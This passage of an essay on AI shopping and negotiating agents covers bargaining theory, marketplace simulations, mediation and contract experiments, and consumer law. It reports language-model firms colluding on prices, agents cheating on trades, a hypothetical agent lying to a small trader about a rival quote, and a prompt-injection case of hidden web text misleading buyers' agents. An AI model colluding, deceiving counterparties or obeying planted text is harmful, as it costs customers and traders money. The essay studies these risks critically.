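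A private car sale often has just one serious buyer. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can then achieve everything a designer would want. Suppose each side knows only its own reservation price, the two figures are independent of each other, and their possible ranges overlap. No mechanism can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The sale happens whenever the buyer values the car more than the seller does.
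2. Each side does best on average by being honest, if the other is honest.
3. Nobody who knows their own figure expects to lose by taking part.
4. The mechanism needs no money from outside.

In the used car example, the buyer has no reason to lie if the price he pays doesn't depend on his own report, so suppose he pays the seller's minimum of $12,000. For the same reason, suppose the seller receives the buyer's limit of $15,000. Both will now be honest, but someone outside the trade has to supply the $3,000 difference. The proof shows that any other way of meeting the first three conditions requires at least as much outside money on average.

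The standard example shows how much is lost through bluffing. The buyer's limit *v* and the seller's minimum *c* each lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For the car, 0 could stand for $10,000 and 1 for $20,000. Each side names one figure, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two figures.

If both are honest, they trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*. The surplus from a trade is *d* = *v* − *c*, which has density 1 − *d* between 0 and 1. Counting pairs that don't trade as zero, the average surplus is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Each side gets half, or about 0.083.

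But each side can do better by bluffing. In the standard equilibrium, the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The buyer's formula is his best response to the seller's asks, which are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. If he raises a bid *b* slightly, he makes a few more trades, each worth *v* − *b* to him. He also pays half of the increase on every trade he would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The two effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives the formula. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

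With these formulas, a sale happens only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The average total gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 0.141, so each side gains about 0.070 on average. Bluffing destroys 5/32 of the surplus, about 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved that in this evenly spread case, no mechanism that meets the other three conditions can preserve more of the surplus.

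A seller with a minimum of $12,000 asks for $13,833, a buyer with a limit of $15,000 bids $14,167, and they trade at $14,000. If the buyer's limit were $14,000, he would bid $13,500 and they would not trade, although any price between $12,000 and $14,000 would have left both better off.

Suppose that only the seller is honest and the buyer keeps bidding as before. Buyers with limits below 1/4 never traded in the equilibrium, so their bids were arbitrary; suppose they now bid their true limits. A bid of *b* exceeds an honest ask with probability *b* and earns the seller *b*²/4 on average. The buyer's average gain is *bv* − 3*b*²/4. Averaged over all buyers, these gains are 5/96 for the seller and 41/384 for the buyer, or about 0.052 and 0.107. A buyer who knows that the seller is honest can do still better by bidding only 2*v*/3.

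| Behaviour | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Share of surplus realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Both strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
| Honest seller, buyer bids as in the equilibrium | 0.052 | 0.107 | 95% |
| Honest seller, buyer takes full advantage | 0.037 | 0.111 | 89% |

If both sides switched from bluffing to honesty, each would gain about $130 per encounter on the car's scale. But a seller who switches alone loses at least $180, and a buyer who meets an honest seller gains about $280 by bluffing. One honest agent increases the total surplus, but the other side gains more than the entire increase. A provider that trained only its own agents to name their true limits would give its customers' money to customers of less scrupulous providers.

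Honesty in this sense requires more than not lying. An agent that asks for $13,833 is making an offer, and it lies only if it says that this is the seller's minimum. A rule-bound agent can therefore play the strategic equilibrium without lying, and the 16% is still lost.

Designers can give up one of the four conditions to keep the other three. If a marketplace fixes the price at $15,000 in advance and asks both sides whether they accept, neither can gain by lying. But only a quarter of pairs will trade, and those trades will realise 75% of the possible surplus, which is less than if everyone bluffed.

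A larger market can remove the incentive to lie while losing a smaller share of the gains from trade. Aldridge describes a 1992 procedure by Preston McAfee that sacrifices at most one sale, the least valuable. Suppose three buyers would pay $16,000, $15,000 and $13,500 for similar cars, and three sellers would accept $11,000, $12,000 and $13,000. The procedure cancels the third sale, which would have produced a gain of only $500, and uses that buyer's and seller's figures to set prices for the others. The two remaining buyers pay $13,500 each, and the two remaining sellers receive $13,000 each. No one can improve their own price by lying, and the two sales produce $8,000 of the possible $8,500 in gains, although the marketplace keeps $1,000 of it. With a single buyer and a single seller, the sale sacrificed would be the only one available.

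### Software that the other side can inspect

Both sides would be safe if each could promise to be honest only when the other was. People can't easily make such a promise believable in a one-off sale, but programs might. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs that can read each other. A seller's program could state the seller's true minimum price if the buyer's program contained the same rule, and bluff otherwise. Honesty would then be an equilibrium, because a buyer who submitted a matching program would gain 0.083 on average, while one who submitted a bluffing program would face a bluffing seller and gain only 0.070.

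The weak point is the figure the principal types in. A seller can enter a false minimum of $13,833, and the program will faithfully report it. A buyer who inspects the code will find nothing wrong. The theorem still applies, with the two principals as the players. Letting the buyer inspect the seller's instructions as well would reveal her real minimum, which she most needs to keep secret. Large language models add a practical difficulty, since nobody can tell from a model's billions of parameters whether it will bluff.

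Software could get around the theorem if it had evidence that the principal couldn't fake. A dealer's purchase invoices and standing offers from other buyers nearly determine the least the dealer should accept, so that figure would no longer be private. A private seller's minimum may depend on how attached she is to the car, which no invoice can show.

A dealership and a company that buys fleets of cars could also commit in advance, binding their agents to an honest procedure for the next thousand sales before either knew its figure for any particular car. The third condition would then apply only to the arrangement as a whole, and mechanisms exist that meet the other three. But in the uniform case, if the two sides gain equally on average, a buyer whose limit turned out to be the lowest possible would have to expect a loss of about $833 on that car. A firm can absorb this over a thousand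 sales. The procedure works only if buyers can't back out, and someone buying a single car would want to back out when facing such a loss.

Shahidi and colleagues propose advance commitment for a related problem. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the employer could infer something from the question. If both sides commit their agents to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, the employer can no longer infer anything from the question. This protects the applicant's privacy, but it doesn't give either side a reason to reveal the salary it would settle for.

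### Markets designed for agents

Shahidi and colleagues see more promise in designs that failed to spread because they were too demanding for people. In the *deferred acceptance* procedure, for example, applicants propose to their favourite employer, each employer provisionally keeps the best proposals and rejects the rest, and rejected applicants move down their lists until every applicant has been kept or has run out of employers. The result leaves no applicant and employer who would both prefer each other to their matches, and applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences. But applicants have to rank every employer, and there may be thousands. An agent could draft that ranking from a paragraph about what its principal wants.

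The procedure produces the stable matching that is best for the side that proposes and worst for the side that receives proposals, so whoever writes the rules decides which side it favors.

Aldridge notes that existing technical standards let agents reach a shop's systems, pay and prove their identity, but don't settle who gets a scarce item that many agents want. She tested her own design in a simulated sale of ten headphones to ten shoppers, with agents reporting how much weight their principals put on features such as sound quality. The design aimed to leave every shopper better off than a random draw would. When all ten had mainstream tastes, the procedure correctly reported that this was impossible. After she replaced four of them with shoppers who had unusual tastes, it achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total benefit, but one shopper still did worse than in a random draw and could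 have gained by misreporting.

### The advantage of answering first

The most detailed test of an open market with AI agents on both sides is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find a business that offered one to three particular items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The agent could search, exchange messages, receive priced proposals and pay. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise.

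Customers' agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers when they received the three best matches directly, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though in at least one case it was smaller. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible when offers are alike or delay is harmful.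 But if most customers' agents do it, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices, and a good restaurant that replies slowly loses customers because their agents never compare it with the others.

The order of search results mattered much less. The leading models chose the first, second and third of three identical businesses almost equally often, though one small model picked the third up to two-thirds of the time.

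Later studies examined the order of a list, not the order in which offers arrive, and they disagree about how serious the problem is. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York, showing each choice in two orders. Five models, all small, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves to some degree. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge when its listing contains a persuasive marketing cue, found that shopping agents had a strong bias towards the first option listed.

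A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by collecting proposals for a minute and releasing them together. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) uses a similar procedure, in which four merchants submit offers simultaneously without seeing each other's. But its simulated customers always choose the offer that benefits them most, so it can't show whether the procedure would correct an agent's bias.

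Stock exchanges have more experience with this remedy. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange treats all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous and clears them at one price, so traders gain nothing by being a microsecond faster. Aldridge, whose company is developing a rival design, stresses that batches delay the release of new prices. She cites a study of Taiwan's stock exchange, which replaced batches with continuous trading in 2020. The study found that share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more efficient, but fast traders benefited disproportionately and ordinary investors in smaller companies lost more. A minute's delay matters much less to someone choosing a restaurant than to someone trading shares.

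Releasing the offers simultaneously wouldn't make an agent compare them. If the agent favours whichever proposal it reads first, shuffling the proposals gives every restaurant an equal chance but leaves the customer with a random restaurant. Kireyev's method of showing each choice in more than one order could help. A marketplace could present the proposals twice, in opposite orders, and hold the payment if the agent's choice changed.

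## Mediators, binding contracts and enforced penalties

Even when two agents have agreed on a price, either of them can still fail to deliver. Suppose they have settled on $13,500 for the used car. The buyer's agent has to send the money, the seller's agent has to sign over the car, and each must act before it knows what the other has done. The car is worth $12,000 to the seller and $15,000 to the buyer, so there are four possible results:

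| | Buyer's agent pays | Buyer's agent doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent hands over the car | Seller +$1,500, buyer +$1,500 | Seller −$12,000, buyer +$15,000 |
| Seller's agent keeps the car | Seller +$13,500, buyer −$13,500 | Nobody gains or loses |

If no court or review site will punish cheating, a purely loyal agent does better by cheating, whatever the other agent does. Keeping the car earns the seller $13,500 instead of $1,500 if the buyer pays, and saves her $12,000 if he doesn't. The buyer's agent has the same incentive, so both cheat and the sale falls through. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. One honest agent can't solve it, because a seller whose agent always keeps its word will lose the car to a buyer whose agent doesn't.

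### A mediator that acts for both sides

In game theory, a *mediator* is a reliable party that offers to act for the players according to a rule it has announced in advance. It can't force anyone to use it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in the 2000s. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives a rule that solves the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate to the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player.

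In the car sale, the mediator exchanges the car for the money if both agents have delegated. If only one has, the mediator withholds what that agent's side was supposed to hand over. The seller's agent can't do better than to delegate. If the buyer's agent has delegated too, the seller gains $1,500, whereas cheating would gain her nothing because the mediator would withhold the money. If the buyer's agent hasn't delegated, the mediator withholds the car, just as a cheating agent would. The same reasoning applies to the buyer's agent, so two purely loyal agents complete an honest sale. In Tennenholtz's example, the mediator raises each player's payoff from 1 to 4, and the players can't both do better by abandoning it together.

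An escrow service does roughly the same job, but Tennenholtz's rule is harsher in one respect because it depends only on who has delegated. If a trusting buyer pays the seller directly while the seller's agent has delegated, the mediator withholds the car and the buyer loses $13,500. An escrow service that checked for payment could release the car or require a refund.

The mediator also does not change how the parties divide the surplus. At a price of $14,900, the seller gains $2,900 and the buyer $100, and both agents still have reason to delegate. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies, because the mediator has only the reservation prices that the two sides choose to report.

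The human mediators who help with divorces and pay disputes, also called conciliators, talk to both sides and suggest terms, which take effect only if the parties agree. They may tell one side that its offer is unfair. Tennenholtz's mediator, by contrast, carries out the deal without having to judge whether it is fair. It applies a published rule, whereas a broker who represents both buyer and seller uses judgment on behalf of both. A language model that decided which trades on a platform were reasonable would be more like the broker.

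### Contracts and six language models

A binding contract can solve the same problem by changing what each side gains. Suppose both agents agree that if only one side performs, the other pays $14,000. A seller who takes the money and keeps the car is then $500 worse off instead of $13,500 better off. A buyer who takes the car without paying gains $1,000, less than the $1,500 from an honest purchase. Each side now does better by performing, whatever the other does, provided that someone can collect the $14,000.

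In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such arrangements using six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them.

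The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column shows what happened when better-performing models gradually replaced the others over 1,000 simulated steps, as they might if users kept switching to whichever agent earned more.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Playing the same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
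| Changing partners, with a record of each one's recent actions | 32% | Not tested |
| Changing partners, with a fuller record | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

With no arrangement in place, the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection eliminated it. With mediation or contracts, selection instead eliminated the models that cooperated badly. Such rules could therefore protect a considerate agent from losing its customers to a ruthless one.

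Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can also support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more of a partner's history made things worse. An accurate record doesn't help if agents draw the wrong conclusions from it, though newer models may use such records better.

Contracts produced the most cooperation but divided the gains unevenly. Before selection, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning averaged 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% and GPT-4o 45%. An agent can average more than 100% in these games only if others get less. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents bargaining over their own contracts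 performed poorly when their positions were asymmetric. Most buyers and sellers are in asymmetric positions, so a customer with a weak agent could end up bound by a bad contract.

### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar arrangements in a simulated barter market. Each of its 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for every unit it produced and gained 3 for every unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. The market ran for 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added saboteurs that always cheated, and by the end these made up 16 of the 34 traders.

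They ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules. In every run, the agents could send messages and remember how their partners had behaved.

| Rules | Points per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| An outside regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
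| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Contracts did worse here than having no formal rules, even though they did best in CoopEval. They probably did worse because of the effort they required. Agents had to propose and sign a contract for each trade, whereas delegating to the mediator took a single action. They often refused contracts or let them lapse, so they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They also breached 21% of the contracts that came due. Separate contracts probably make more sense for large purchases, such as a car, than for small ones, such as a bag of onions.

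Mediation's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, with one model, so some of the differences could be chance. They also told agents that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection", which may have encouraged the agents to delegate.

Gains were less evenly spread under mediation than under regulation, with Gini coefficients of 0.221 and 0.068 respectively (0 means that everyone gets the same). This is unsurprising given the mediator's options. The agents could vote for it to carry out trades on the proposed terms, split the difference when the two sides proposed different quantities, or cancel. The simulation calls the first option "execute_fair", but it enforces any terms that both sides accept, even if a desperate trader agrees to give five units for one.

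Ng and Shen also cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that when contracts can't cover every eventuality, no mechanism can close the whole gap between what self-interested agents achieve and the best result for the group, but agents that care about the group's welfare can. Suppose the car's battery dies between the agreement and the pickup, and the contract doesn't mention batteries. The seller could replace it for $100, while the buyer would have to pay $300. A loyal agent for the seller leaves the problem to the buyer. A fair-minded agent that gives the buyer's loss a weight of one half counts it as $150, so it pays the $100 to replace the battery. The agents could renegotiate instead, but only if the delay and trouble cost less than the $200 saved by having the seller replace the battery.

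### Cooperation at the customer's expense

When a buyer and a seller both keep their word, their cooperation benefits the counterparty, but cooperation doesn't do this in every CoopEval game. In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns that price minus $2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so rational sellers both choose $2.

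CoopEval counts $5 each as full cooperation, but to the sellers' customers, who aren't players in the game, it would look like price-fixing. The 80% figure for contracts therefore partly reflects how well contracts help sellers avoid competing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents collude. Mediators carry this risk too, since one that serves two sellers faithfully can harm their customers.

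Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested ways to stop this kind of cooperation. They put two firms, each run by a language model, in a market with two products. The firms repeatedly chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. They could collude without communicating if each concentrated on its cheaper product and left the other to its rival.

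The market had three versions, with 90 runs of each spread over six combinations of models. In the first, the firms were free to do as they liked. In the second, a notice in each firm's instructions banned collusion and dividing up the market. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, with a minimum of $200.

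| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Average severity, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The difference between the written ban and no rules is too small to count as a reliable improvement. For two firms running on GPT-5 Mini, average severity rose from 2.93 with no rules to 3.60 with the ban. Penalties reduced average severity in all six combinations of models.

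Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a standard condition for deterrence. If *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes collusion, *S* the resulting loss and *G* the gain from colluding, penalties deter a selfish firm when *p* × *S* is at least *G*. If collusion earns a firm an extra $200 and the regulator catches and punishes half of all cases, the penalty must be at least $400. When a ban carries no penalty, *S* is zero, so the ban restrains only firms that care about obeying it.

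### How far the result reaches

The study is good evidence against relying on a paragraph of instructions, but it doesn't test whether a disposition to deal fairly would work. The ban appeared in the same prompt that told the model to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and the developers had not trained the models to follow it. A model trained for months to keep certain limits might behave differently. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution for this reason, although Claude agents have still colluded in some tests.

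The comparison also favoured the penalties. The regulator watched for high market concentration and for firms that specialised in one product, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded the severity of collusion by the same two measures. The penalty notices included instructions to diversify across products, so a firm could comply and improve its grade without competing any harder on price.

The firms also needed a lot of policing. The regulator issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. This looks more like continual correction than a threat that rarely has to be carried out.

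It's not clear that buyers were better off, because the study doesn't report the prices they paid. Suppose it used the same pricing as the experiment it builds on, by Lin and colleagues, where the price of each product is $100 minus half the total output. Two firms that compete normally on both products would charge about $63, while a monopolist with costs of $40 per unit would charge $70. But firms can divide the market without charging the monopoly price. In Lin and colleagues' runs, one firm often made about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. The price would then be $57.50, lower than under normal competition, even though one firm dominates each product.

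Specialisation also saves money here, since each firm concentrates on the product it can make for $40. Making firms diversify shifts some production to the firm that spends $50 to make the same product. The firms' total profit was 16% lower with penalties than with no rules, but this could reflect fines and higher costs as well as lower prices. A study would have to count customers as parties and measure what they paid to find out whether they were treated more fairly.

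### Choosing which agents may trade

All of these arrangements apply after principals have chosen their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue for intervening earlier, when principals choose a model and its tools. As in strategic delegation, how well each choice works depends on the other side's agent.

In the main example, two firms send agents to negotiate a contract. Each firm chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and firm 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool strengthens firm 2's position but costs money. Without intervention, both firms choose the cheap model and firm 2 adds the tool. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model.

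| Situation | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| The platform bans the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Both use expensive models, without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

The ban produces the highest total of the three, but firm 1 gets more than the whole increase and firm 2 loses slightly. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can benefit one party at another's expense, and suggest that designers could require that nobody ends up worse off. The ban alone would fail this test, but it would pass if firm 1 also paid 0.10 to firm 2, leaving firm 1 with 4.52 and firm 2 with 3.95. The bottom row passes without a payment, but the platform would have to keep both firms from switching to the cheap model.

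They also used data from bargaining games between 13 language models. In equilibrium, the combined payoff was about 0.073. Restricting both sides to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised it by 11.3%. The selection had to leave out one old Gemini model, because including it meant the two sides could also settle on a worse result than with no restriction. Recommending a pair of models and giving both sides vouchers for following the recommendation raised the combined payoff by 29.6%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff. These figures are calculated from recorded results, and nobody has tested whether real firms would respond as predicted.

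Madmon and Tennenholtz aim mainly to increase the total, but a platform could use the same approach to make fair-minded agents viable. If it admitted only agents that meet a standard of fair dealing, sellers couldn't switch to tougher ones. The platform would have to test each agent first, and a principal could still give an approved agent false information.

### Who chooses and watches the mediator

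In both CoopEval and the barter market, the agents chose the mediator's rule by voting. Ng and Shen's agents voted only once, before the saboteurs arrived, so the saboteurs had no say. The same arrangement would bind honest newcomers to rules they never voted on. In commerce, the marketplace operator would more likely write the rule, and it has its own interests.

Even a mediator with modest powers can decide who benefits. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two firms have to choose the same format for their agents' messages. Free-form language gives firm 1 a payoff of 5 and firm 2 a payoff of 3, a structured format reverses these payoffs, and each firm loses 2 if their choices don't match. The mediator promises each firm a bonus of 8 if it chooses free-form language and the other doesn't. Both firms then choose free-form language, so the mediator never pays the bonus. It could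 have secured the opposite result in the same way, also without paying. A fairer mediator would toss a coin and recommend the winning format to both firms, which gives each a payoff of 4 on average.

The theory assumes that the mediator is reliable, but a mediator may favor some parties over others. In *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators*, Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz study how much worse off society as a whole is when people can take part only through an intermediary that tries to do the best for its own clients. Something similar could happen if the buyers on a marketplace all used one company's agents and the sellers another's. The mediator's information also matters. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that one class of mediators, defined by the information they have, can produce "fair and efficient outcomes". In the car sale, a mediator that knew both reservation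 prices could set an even split, but it would also know the highest fee that each side would pay.

The mediators in both experiments charged nothing. In the car sale, a mediator could charge each side $1,400 and both agents would still delegate, because each would still gain $100, which is better than no sale. The mediator would then keep $2,800 of the $3,000 surplus. Competing mediators could drive the fee down, but only if buyers and sellers could easily switch to them together.

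Public records would make some abuses easier to catch. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' regulator publishes its rules before the market opens and logs every penalty in a file that it can add to but not alter. An auditor could use such a log to check whether a mediator had charged everyone the announced fee. The log wouldn't help a seller who thinks $1,400 is too much but has nowhere else to find buyers.

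## Platform rules and consumer-protection law

Sellers who have nowhere else to find buyers depend on the law to limit what a marketplace, or an agent trading on it, may do to them. Consumer law protects these sellers less than it protects their customers, because it mainly covers people who buy from businesses. Its drafters also wrote it for human buyers who read the page on the screen, but an agent may close a deal without anyone seeing a page.

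### What the law already requires

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair, whether or not it misleads anyone, if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition.

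The European Union's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers what traders do before, during and after a sale, and it applies to any trader that targets EU consumers, even from abroad, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it. The directive bans misleading statements and omissions, and aggressive practices such as harassment. A general clause also bans other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the decisions of the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A car dealer may call a car the best in town, because the average consumer doesn't take that literally, but falsely claiming that another buyer is coming at four o'clock is misleading, whether the claim comes from a salesman or an AI agent.

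Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, and they are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, explains how it applies them to software. A firm is responsible for an AI agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A firm that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

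In the CMA's examples, an agent that handles refunds must respect customers' statutory rights and any longer returns period the firm has promised. If an agent looks for the cheapest deals, the firm should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Firms should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and have an experienced person review the conversations regularly. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the statutes behind it are.

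This approach deals with one danger of delegation, that people will tell an agent to get the best price and not ask how. A business can't defend itself by saying it never told its agent to lie.

These laws mostly cover fair process and rarely address fair division. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms keeps courts from reviewing whether a price is adequate, as long as the contract states it in plain language. If a dealer's agent honestly bargains the used-car buyer up to $14,900, the buyer has no claim under these laws, even though the dealer takes $2,900 of the $3,000 surplus.

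### Deceiving the software instead of the buyer

Suppose a dealer's web page tells AI agents, in white type on a white background that the buyer never sees, that every similar car in the area has been sold. The buyer's agent reads this, stops looking and pays $14,900. The dealer has used a form of *prompt injection*, the planting of text where an agent will read it and may take it as fact or as an instruction.

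The hidden line is false and cost the buyer money, but it did not mislead a consumer directly. A European court could treat misleading the agent as misleading the buyer, much as it might if the dealer had lied to the buyer's human assistant. The court would then have to decide how sceptical a reasonable agent should be. The case would be harder if the line only told agents to buy the car at once, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

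*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, concludes that EU law protects consumers from *dark patterns* (manipulative designs such as a hidden "cancel" button) but has no equivalent protection for agents acting on their behalf. The American ban on unfair practices looks better suited because it depends on harm. Buyers can't reasonably avoid text they can't see, and hidden instructions have no obvious benefit for consumers or competition.

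Hidden text is easy to judge morally, but a seller can also influence an agent without saying anything false. Agents in Microsoft's simulated marketplace favoured the earliest offer, so a seller could gain an advantage by replying first. Food companies have long paid supermarkets for shelves at eye level, and few people call that fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, expects regulators to have trouble separating legitimate persuasion and advertising from interference with an agent.

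Some protections also stop working because they depend on showing the consumer something on a screen. In the EU, a consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, usually by pressing a button that says so. CERRE considers it unresolved whether an agent can do this for the consumer. When an agent connects directly to a shop's computer system, there may be no button, and CERRE describes compliance with many such rules as "structurally impossible".

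Other rules assume that people can absorb only so much information. An agent can read forty pages of terms, so short terms may matter less to the buyer and accurate terms more. The agent may still order the wrong product, and CERRE finds that existing law offers little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the trader should bear the loss.

### A consumer's agent and a small trader

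Consumer law favours buyers because they are usually weaker than the businesses they buy from, but a capable agent can make the buyer the stronger party. Suppose a woman who restores furniture on her own quotes £550 to repair a table. The customer's agent has contacted forty restorers that morning and falsely tells her that one of them will do it for £400, so she lowers her price to £420.

She would have broken consumer law by telling the customer a similar lie, but his agent didn't break it, because those rules bind traders and he isn't one. She could sue for misrepresentation, but she would have to show that no such quote existed, and £130 is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The agent's provider is a trader, but its customer is the man with the table, so the CMA's guidance on how firms should treat their own customers gives her little protection.

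American law may help her a little more, because the FTC also protects small businesses from deception. But its cases have mostly involved firms that sell small businesses things such as unwanted directory listings, not customers who haggle with them.

An agent can also hurt a small trader without lying. Consumers in the EU and Britain have 14 days to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason, and the trader has to refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The right exists because online shoppers can't handle the goods before buying. Few people use it to keep looking for a lower price, because that takes effort. An agent could order a lamp, keep searching for 13 days and return the lamp if it found the same one elsewhere and the saving covered the cost of return postage.

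A loyal agent would have good reason to do this, and so would a rule-bound agent, since it would not be lying or breaking the law. Only an agent that gave some weight to the trader's costs, or lawmakers who changed the rule, would spare her. Shortening the period would also reduce protection for shoppers without agents, who use the right much as its drafters intended.

### Private sales

Most consumer law does not apply when both sides are private individuals. In the Toronto keyboard sale, in which Muse misled the buyer, neither party was a business. A buyer in that position can rely only on the general law of contract and fraud. In England, for example, goods sold privately must match their description, but only business sellers have to guarantee satisfactory quality.

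The woman who misread her inherited car would be better off if her buyer were a dealer, at least in Britain, where the law on unfair practices also covers firms that buy from consumers. A dealer who told her that the rare version was the standard model would break that law. If the dealer said nothing, it is much less certain that this would count as omitting information she needed. These rules don't apply to a private enthusiast, even if his agent knows as much about cars as any dealer.

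### Model rules and the EU proposal

European lawyers began working on these gaps before shopping agents were widely available. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* reviewed the existing directives, including their treatment of "informed decisions" and manipulation. In 2025 the institute, an association of judges, academics and practising lawyers, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts.

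It attributes an assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it, while keeping consumer law in force for the resulting contract. It also calls for providers to disclose conflicts of interest, and for traders not to manipulate assistants or put up unjustified barriers against them. The principle on manipulation would cover the white text on the dealer's page. Model rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

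The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add rules on dark patterns, influencers, subscriptions and other digital practices. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, calls Article 26 the most important provision for businesses that build or use AI. Article 26 would apply to traders that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts on the consumers' behalf, whether the software is a shop's own assistant or an independent agent.

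The first time consumers use such an agent, they would have to choose between three settings:

- They confirm every contract that the agent proposes.
- They confirm only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
- They let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

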